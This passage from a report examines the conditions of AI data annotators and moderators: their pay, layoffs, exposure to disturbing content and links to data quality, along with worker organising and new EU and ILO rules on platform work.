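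Data workers may have little protection even after years at one firm. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a woman she calls Grace, who had worked for Sama for over ten years and earned about $230 a month before tax. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper revealed that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate footage. Grace said that tasks from Meta stopped arriving that night, and that managers threatened whoever had leaked the information. Two months later, Meta ended its work with Sama in Nairobi, and Sama announced that it would lay off Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment.

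### Disturbing material

Some annotators have to look at violence or abuse so that a model or a filter can learn to recognise it. In the best-known case, *Time* magazine found that Sama's workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying such material for ChatGPT.

In the mostly Kenyan survey, 54 of the 63 people who answered the question about problems reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Nearly everyone in the sample had been a moderator, so these figures may not apply to people who do less distressing work, such as labelling road signs.

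The American survey covers a wider range of tasks. Seventy percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or change projects, but 11 percent believed they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A worker at Telus, a Canadian vendor, described seeing videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and said that opting out might leave no tasks. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their employer offered no mental health support.

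The Egyptian study gives no figures on disturbing material. None of the three surveys compared these workers' health with that of similar people in other jobs, so they can show that workers report distress but not how much of it came from the material rather than from other sources of stress, such as low pay and fear of dismissal.

### Why people want to keep these jobs

Many of the American respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. They could work at home, take breaks as needed and fit work around a child's nap. A third had a disability, and some could not manage a job that required commuting. One woman had moved to online work after catching COVID three times at a campus job. Egyptian workers also valued working from home, though money was the main reason for 83 percent of them.

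Companies emphasise this flexibility. Scale AI told SOMO that people on its platforms "choose when and how much they work". That is partly true, but someone who has to watch a screen for tasks at three in the morning has less choice than this suggests. A company can also offer flexible hours and still pay for training and explain suspensions.

Appen, another large vendor, told SOMO that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offered its workers counselling. OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it has strict rules on fair pay and safety for its subcontractors and acts when subcontractors break them. These replies are more useful than an appeal to flexibility because outsiders could check them. But outsiders would need to know which vendors a company uses and what those vendors pay, and companies mostly keep this secret.

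### Experts on short projects

Models now answer ordinary questions well, so developers increasingly need annotators who can spot a mistake in advanced chemistry or a legal argument. These specialists can earn far more than the workers in these surveys. Community Alignment's platform paid people in expensive countries up to $90 an hour for their opinions, and specialist work can pay more. But if a project lasts only three weeks, even a well-paid annotator may earn little over the year.

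Contractors in general also earn less than advertisements for specialists suggest. The independent contractors in the American survey earned a median of about $21 an hour, after the researchers excluded two much higher figures. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic paid expert raters $28 to $32 an hour if it employed them directly and $18 to $22 for the same work if they were hired through staffing firms. GlobalLogic had just laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI.

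Workers hired for their degrees may not get work that uses them. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. At Outlier, someone who did not know the subject marked down a business expert's answer. When workers appealed, managers sometimes told them to raise their average by doing more tasks.

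Demand can also shift quickly from one group of workers to another. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and announced it would hire many more specialists. Specialists may be safer for now, but their work helps make them less necessary. In California, an analyst at Mercor, a platform known for recruiting experts, was training a model to choose job candidates as a recruiter would. Of all the American respondents, 36 percent thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs.

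### How conditions could affect the data

Poor conditions may harm the data as well as the worker. Among the American respondents, 69 percent had an expected time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described being allowed five minutes to check a YouTube video of up to three hours. Taking longer to check carefully can also lower a worker's hourly pay. At a rate of $14 an hour, someone who takes ten minutes but is paid for five effectively earns $7 an hour.

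Time pressure can also push workers to use AI. Dias found that Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen had to judge 40 an hour to earn $3.50. Some posts were about politics or a recent flood, and workers often asked ChatGPT for help. Andrew Lauzon, an expert rater at GlobalLogic who helped evaluate Google's AI, said that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they didn't know something.

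Unclear grading removes another chance to improve. Eighty-six percent of the American respondents said the requirements for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work. A rater who wrongly believes that every fourth year is a leap year won't learn otherwise from an unexplained rejection, and may instead change something that was right.

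Bad instructions are especially damaging because every annotator follows them. One fact-checker in Florida guessed that they caused 75 percent of unusable work. Annotators are often the first to notice when an instruction makes no sense, but they have reasons to keep quiet. In the survey, whose respondents were mostly Kenyan, 52 of 63 people feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. A manager who hears nothing about a bad instruction may then mistake disagreement between annotators for carelessness, as Harvey and colleagues also describe.

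All of this comes from workers' accounts, and none of the three surveys measured accuracy. Experiments offer some direct evidence. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, gave 307 people an image-labelling task with different instructions and payments. People given clear rules were 14 percent more accurate than those given vague standards. Extra payment also improved accuracy, and the group given both did best, with 87.5 percent accuracy.

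In an older experiment, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay on Mechanical Turk and found that people who earned more did more work, but not better work. This is not very surprising, because paying for each completed task gives people a reason to do more tasks. Both experiments were short, and neither tested how months of insecurity or unpaid waiting affect judgement. There is therefore good evidence that clear instructions improve accuracy, but the evidence for higher pay is mixed. There is much less evidence that secure contracts improve accuracy, though they are worth having for the workers' sake anyway.

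### Who can change the terms

Vendors set the wages, but they may have little room to raise them. SOMO's analysis is mostly about the bargaining power of vendors and their clients, not workers' contracts. A single client can account for 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while a large AI company has several vendors to choose from.

Google once provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. In 2023, American workers on a Google project at Appen won a raise from $10 to about $14 an hour after organising with the Alphabet Workers Union. The next year, Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to be more efficient, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. The order of events doesn't prove that Google left because of the raise, but other vendors could easily conclude that it did.

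Workers can also suffer from business deals unrelated to their pay. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, reportedly worried about exposing its plans to a rival, decided to leave, and other clients followed. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. The company told SOMO there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected the earnings or opportunities of people on its platforms. The cuts may have had several causes, but losing a client that reportedly brought in a fifth of its revenue must have been one of them.

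Large companies could use the same power to improve conditions. Amazon already checks the data security of the vendors it recommends to its cloud customers, and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. SOMO found no sign that it checks how those vendors treat workers. Adding wages and a right of appeal to those checks would be simple in principle. But the checks would do little for workers if the client then chose the cheapest vendor or set impossible deadlines.

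### Workers' organisations and research

Kenyan annotators have formed the Data Labelers Association, which is seeking a code of conduct for the industry. According to AFP, the code would include an employment contract with fair pay, the right to organise and take breaks, and psychological support for people who handle harmful content. Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told Arends that Big Tech follows labour laws in countries that take them seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow". This overstates the case, since Kenya has an Employment Act, which Sama cited when it announced the layoffs. Her complaint applies better to how the law is enforced.

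A local association is in a difficult position if the client can move the work to another country. Kenya's government also wants outsourcing firms to invest and create jobs, so it has a reason not to be too strict with them. A code that covered only Kenyan vendors might drive work away, but Meta or Google would not have the same reason to leave if it required the code of all its vendors.

Organising is also hard for people who never meet. Egyptian workers have built groups on Facebook and WhatsApp, and one told Raymond and colleagues that he now had about 20 such groups. Another said that people who complained together about a pay cut were banned. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms* reports that the rights group Equidem heard of retaliation for organising in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines.

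In 2024, American writers and other staff who produce Google's help pages through the outsourcing firm Accenture negotiated a collective contract. It guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay, and it bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. These workers had a single employer to negotiate with, which people who take tasks from several platforms do not.

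In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers do the research themselves. They choose their own questions, interview colleagues and publish the results as essays, films, podcasts or comics. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist in Berlin, leads the project with colleagues including Krystal Kauffman, a former Mechanical Turk worker. Its name and idea come from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880.

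One of these researchers, Mophat Okinyi, is a former Sama employee who also co-wrote the African supply chain study. For the Inquiry, he looked at what happened to Kenyan workers when Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, closed in their country. Someone who has done the work knows which questions to ask, and colleagues may share things they would hide from a university researcher or a manager. The method is less suited to measuring how common a problem is, because the worker-researchers start with people they know and problems they have experienced. An outside survey could use their findings to write better questions, much as Pidoux and colleagues did with their union.

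### New rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive could address several of these complaints. If a platform controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge workers, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). These rules would have helped the Outlier worker whose suspension was unexplained.

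Only four member states wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had named three of them, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, the day before the deadline, and the fourth appears to be Lithuania. Germany had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but that is slow.

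The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, so it can apply to data workers on platforms, but only for work performed in the EU. Once France passes its law, a person in Lyon who labels images for Clickworker may gain new rights that a person doing the same task in Cairo will not.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, adopted a treaty with a much wider reach on June 12, 2026. Convention 193 is the first binding global standard for platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that it passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, and covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation. The treaty deals with pay, safety, social security and automated management. Some protections, including the right to organise, apply whether or not a person counts as an employee.

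This would help the Egyptian workers, since Egypt's 2025 labour law does not mention platforms. The treaty's definitions also cover subcontracting chains, which should make it harder for a platform to escape its duties by engaging workers through another company. The treaty may not apply to Sama's office staff in Nairobi, who have an ordinary employer, unless Sama counts as a platform or as an intermediary for one. They depend mainly on Kenyan employment law and on how well the government enforces it.

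The convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must then pass and enforce suitable laws. According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and 14 others abstained, including those of India, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. American and Indian data workers are therefore unlikely to gain much from it soon. A country that ratifies it will still have to work out how to make a foreign platform pay a worker whose account the platform has closed.
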